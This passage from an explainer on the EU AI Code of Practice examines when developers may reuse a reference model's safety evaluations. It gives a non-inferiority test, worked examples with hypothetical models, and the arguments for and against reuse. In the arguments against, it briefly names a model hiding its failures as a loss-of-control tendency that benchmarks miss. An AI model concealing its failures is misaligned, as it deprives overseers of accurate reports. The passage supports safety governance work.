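Benchmark scores contain random error, and the developer may not know everything about the reference. The Code therefore requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no number. One way to set it is to borrow a test that medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The new model passes if

(s_new − s_ref) + 1.645 × SE ≤ δ

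where s_new and s_ref are the two scores, SE is the standard error of the difference between them, and δ is the largest increase the developer considers harmless. The left side is the highest increase that is still plausible at 95% confidence.

Suppose δ is three points and both models solve 22% of the tasks. With 100 tasks, the left side is about 9.6 points, so the new model fails despite the equal scores. With 2,000 tasks, it is about 2.2 points, so the new model passes. On a small benchmark, therefore, the new model needs to be clearly weaker than the reference to pass.

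Comparing the measured scores without accounting for measurement error would produce mistakes in both directions. If two equally good models are tested on five independent benchmarks, the new one has about a 3% chance of scoring no higher than the earlier one on any of the five, so the developer would nearly always have to run tests the rule was meant to avoid. If the developer allows a few extra points without calculating the error, a more dangerous model may pass by chance.

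### What the developer may skip

For a risk on which the new model is similarly safe or safer, the developer doesn't have to commission independent external evaluations before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. For other models, the developer must give an adequate number of these outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning if available, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

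Signatories normally publish a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they don't have to do so for a similarly safe model. If all of a signatory's models are similarly safe, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. Signatories must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months, and a model is exempt only if it is similarly safe on every identified risk.

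The developer still has to identify risks, run the light benchmarks and justify its decision in the Model Report. The Code doesn't expressly waive the developer's own evaluations, though the developer can reuse work that is still appropriate. Outsiders may never learn that a developer has used the exemption, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the developer doesn't have to publish even a summary.

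If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete everything it skipped. Suppose the developer used Chat-1 as the reference for three other models, and testers then discover that Chat-1 can give serious help with cyberattacks. The developer loses its justification for all three at once. Six months is a long time if those models share the fault that disqualified Chat-1, and the six-month rule doesn't require the developer to withdraw them in the meantime. Other parts of the Code do require it to act if their risks are no longer acceptable.

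### A child that fails and an unrelated model that passes

Suppose the Code applies to the example family, and Chat-1 has completed the full assessment. The developer wants to use Chat-1 as the reference for cyberattacks. On a light benchmark of 100 security tasks, Chat-1 solves 22 and Code-1 solves 60.

Code-1 fails the comparison with Chat-1 for cyberattacks, although both models have the same parent and the guidelines treat them as one model. For this purpose the Code compares single versions, so the developer can't rely on the family as a whole. Code-1 scores 38 points higher than Chat-1, and its programming training is a known difference that could increase the risk. The developer therefore has to commission external tests for cyberattacks. It might still be able to use Chat-1 as the reference for harmful manipulation, if Code-1 is no more persuasive and its training hasn't weakened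 any safeguards.

Now suppose the developer trains a small model, Mini-1, from scratch, using a different recipe and no answers from its other models as training data. Mini-1 solves 15 of the 100 tasks, a difference of −7 points from Chat-1. Adding 1.645 standard errors, about 9 points, gives a highest plausible increase of two points, which is within the three-point limit. Mini-1 can pass if it has the same safeguards and tools as Chat-1 and the developer foresees no new kind of attack.

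Mini-1 could still fail if the developer published its weights and offered Chat-1 only as an online service. Anyone could then remove Mini-1's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The Code lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the possible sources of risk, so a weaker model can be more dangerous than a stronger one.

A rival company would find it harder to use Chat-1 as a reference. It could ask Chat-1 the same benchmark questions through the public service, but it would also need the weights and enough information for a full assessment. Even a published model might not qualify if its maker kept the training details secret. The rival could overlook a relevant difference if it didn't know that another model had supplied some of the published model's training data.

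### Lighter tests during development

A signatory that waited until just before release to assess a model could discover a dangerous capability months after it appeared. Signatories therefore also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the signatory must look more closely or start a full assessment.

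METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn this into a procedure. The sample company tests its model at "each two-fold increase in effective compute" (computation adjusted for improvements in training methods). It also tests after each post-training phase, before it lets new teams use the model or gives the model new tools, before the model runs significant internal operations, and when new capabilities appear on benchmarks. METR introduced these triggers with "such as" in August 2025 and changed this to "including" in the November revision, which makes them a firmer commitment.

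Base-2 used ten times as much computation as Base-1. If the developer starts counting at Base-1's level, it tests Base-2 at two, four and eight times that amount. If better methods also double the value of each unit of computation, Base-2 counts as having used 20 times as much, and the developer adds a test at 16 times. The evaluator therefore has results for checkpoints that outsiders never see.

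Even a test at every doubling can miss an early warning. In Howe's experiments with small models, the skill appeared after its internal signal but well before the number of training steps had doubled, so both could appear between two tests and be found together. Howe studied one simple skill, so his results don't show how far apart the triggers should be for dangerous capabilities.

When a new model is ready, METR's sample company applies the reference-model test to each risk and records its reasons. If the model passes for a risk, the company may run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within known limits, use fewer external tests, reduce monitoring after release and simplify its reports. It still fully assesses every other risk, watches for unexpected behaviour and changes its decision if new information appears.

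The lighter evaluations go further than the exemptions that Samwald and colleagues name, so copying the sample may not guarantee compliance. METR warns that the sample may not fully follow the Code. In the November revision, it adds that it doesn't believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do

Each of these companies also has its own safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts all three among the developers with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. These thresholds don't determine how much a new model must differ from the last one before the company repeats its tests, so evaluators have to look for that rule separately.

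The date of a company's framework also matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the Code with the frameworks in force in November 2025: version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so a rule from it isn't evidence of how the company decides in late 2026. In any case, all three companies have committed to the Code's requirements, including a full assessment before a new model's release.

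Under the Code, a developer compares a finished model with a reference. With its safety buffer, Google DeepMind instead draws its conclusion about later models before it develops them.

| Practice | What the earlier result can replace | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an assessment of the same model | Parts of the new assessment | Those parts are still appropriate |
| Safe reference model | External tests, outside access and some publication | No higher scores, no new way to cause harm and no known difference that raises the risk |
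| Google DeepMind's safety buffer | An assumption about models not yet tested | The earlier model stays below the alert threshold |

Unlike the reference-model test, the buffer requires a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. Samwald and colleagues require a similar forecast elsewhere. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for capability gains after the assessment. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached.

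Companies also use a predecessor's results to decide where to test more, as Google DeepMind did when it ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some use those results as a baseline, as OpenAI did in GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment tests. The Code allows companies to refer to earlier reports, or to cover several models in one report if readers couldn't understand them separately. So the fact that GPT-6.1 Terra's system card is an addendum doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests.

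The AI Office should learn more than the public does, because a Model Report must explain how the model's training differs from that of the company's other models. The report must also describe in broad terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. With these details, the AI Office could identify some precursors before their successors exist.

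### For and against reusing evaluations

The main argument for reuse is that thorough tests are slow and qualified testers are scarce. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. At that minimum, one team testing the four required risks in sequence would need 16 weeks. The Code even has a rule for developers who search for qualified external evaluators and can't find any. If qualified evaluators spend a month on Mini-1, they have less time for a model that might be dangerous. A fixed reference also gives the developer an incentive to keep using the same benchmarks, which makes results comparable between generations. Using older human trials to estimate uplift would also save time.

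The main argument against reusing an earlier model's evaluation is that light benchmarks may miss the change that matters. METR's sample framework warns that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to the ability to cause real harm. Suppose a benchmark measures single steps of a cyberattack, and the success rate rises from 90% to 93%. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, the chance of completing the attack rises from 3.4% to 9.8%. A developer might dismiss the three-point gain as minor, although the new model would complete the attack almost three times as often.

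The choice of benchmark can also hide a large improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, looked unchanged from Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro but greatly improved on ARC-AGI-2. Neither benchmark tests dangerous capabilities, and the Code requires *relevant* benchmarks, but a developer choosing among relevant ones could also miss a large improvement. Capability benchmarks also provide little evidence about the tendencies that matter most for loss of control, such as whether a model hides its failures.

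The developer also decides whether its own model meets the conditions. The third condition concerns *known* differences, so a company that investigates less may find fewer reasons to run the full tests. If it wrongly claims the exemption, it also removes the outside evaluators most likely to notice the mistake. The AI Office can question the justification, but independent researchers can't if the company publishes no summary.

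The two sides disagree mostly about how often a model that passes the light test is in fact more dangerous. Let q be the probability of this, r the chance that the skipped tests would have revealed it in time, H the harm they would then have prevented and C their cost. Reuse saves more than it risks if

C > q × r × H

Suppose the tests cost €1 million, would catch half of the dangerous cases and prevent €1 billion of harm in each one they caught. If q is 1%, skipping the tests has an expected cost of €5 million, so the developer should run them. If q is 0.1%, the expected cost is €500,000, and reusing the earlier evaluation is reasonable.

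Nobody has published a good estimate of q. Developers could produce one by running the full tests on a random sample of the models that pass the light test and reporting how many are more dangerous than their reference. If none of 100 sampled models were, q could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which in this example is too high to justify skipping the full tests. Until there is better evidence, reuse is easiest to defend when the new model is far weaker than its reference on several relevant tests and has the same safeguards and tools. It is hardest to defend when the new model scores about the same as a reference close to a danger threshold, because a small error in the comparison could mean the new model is actually above the threshold.
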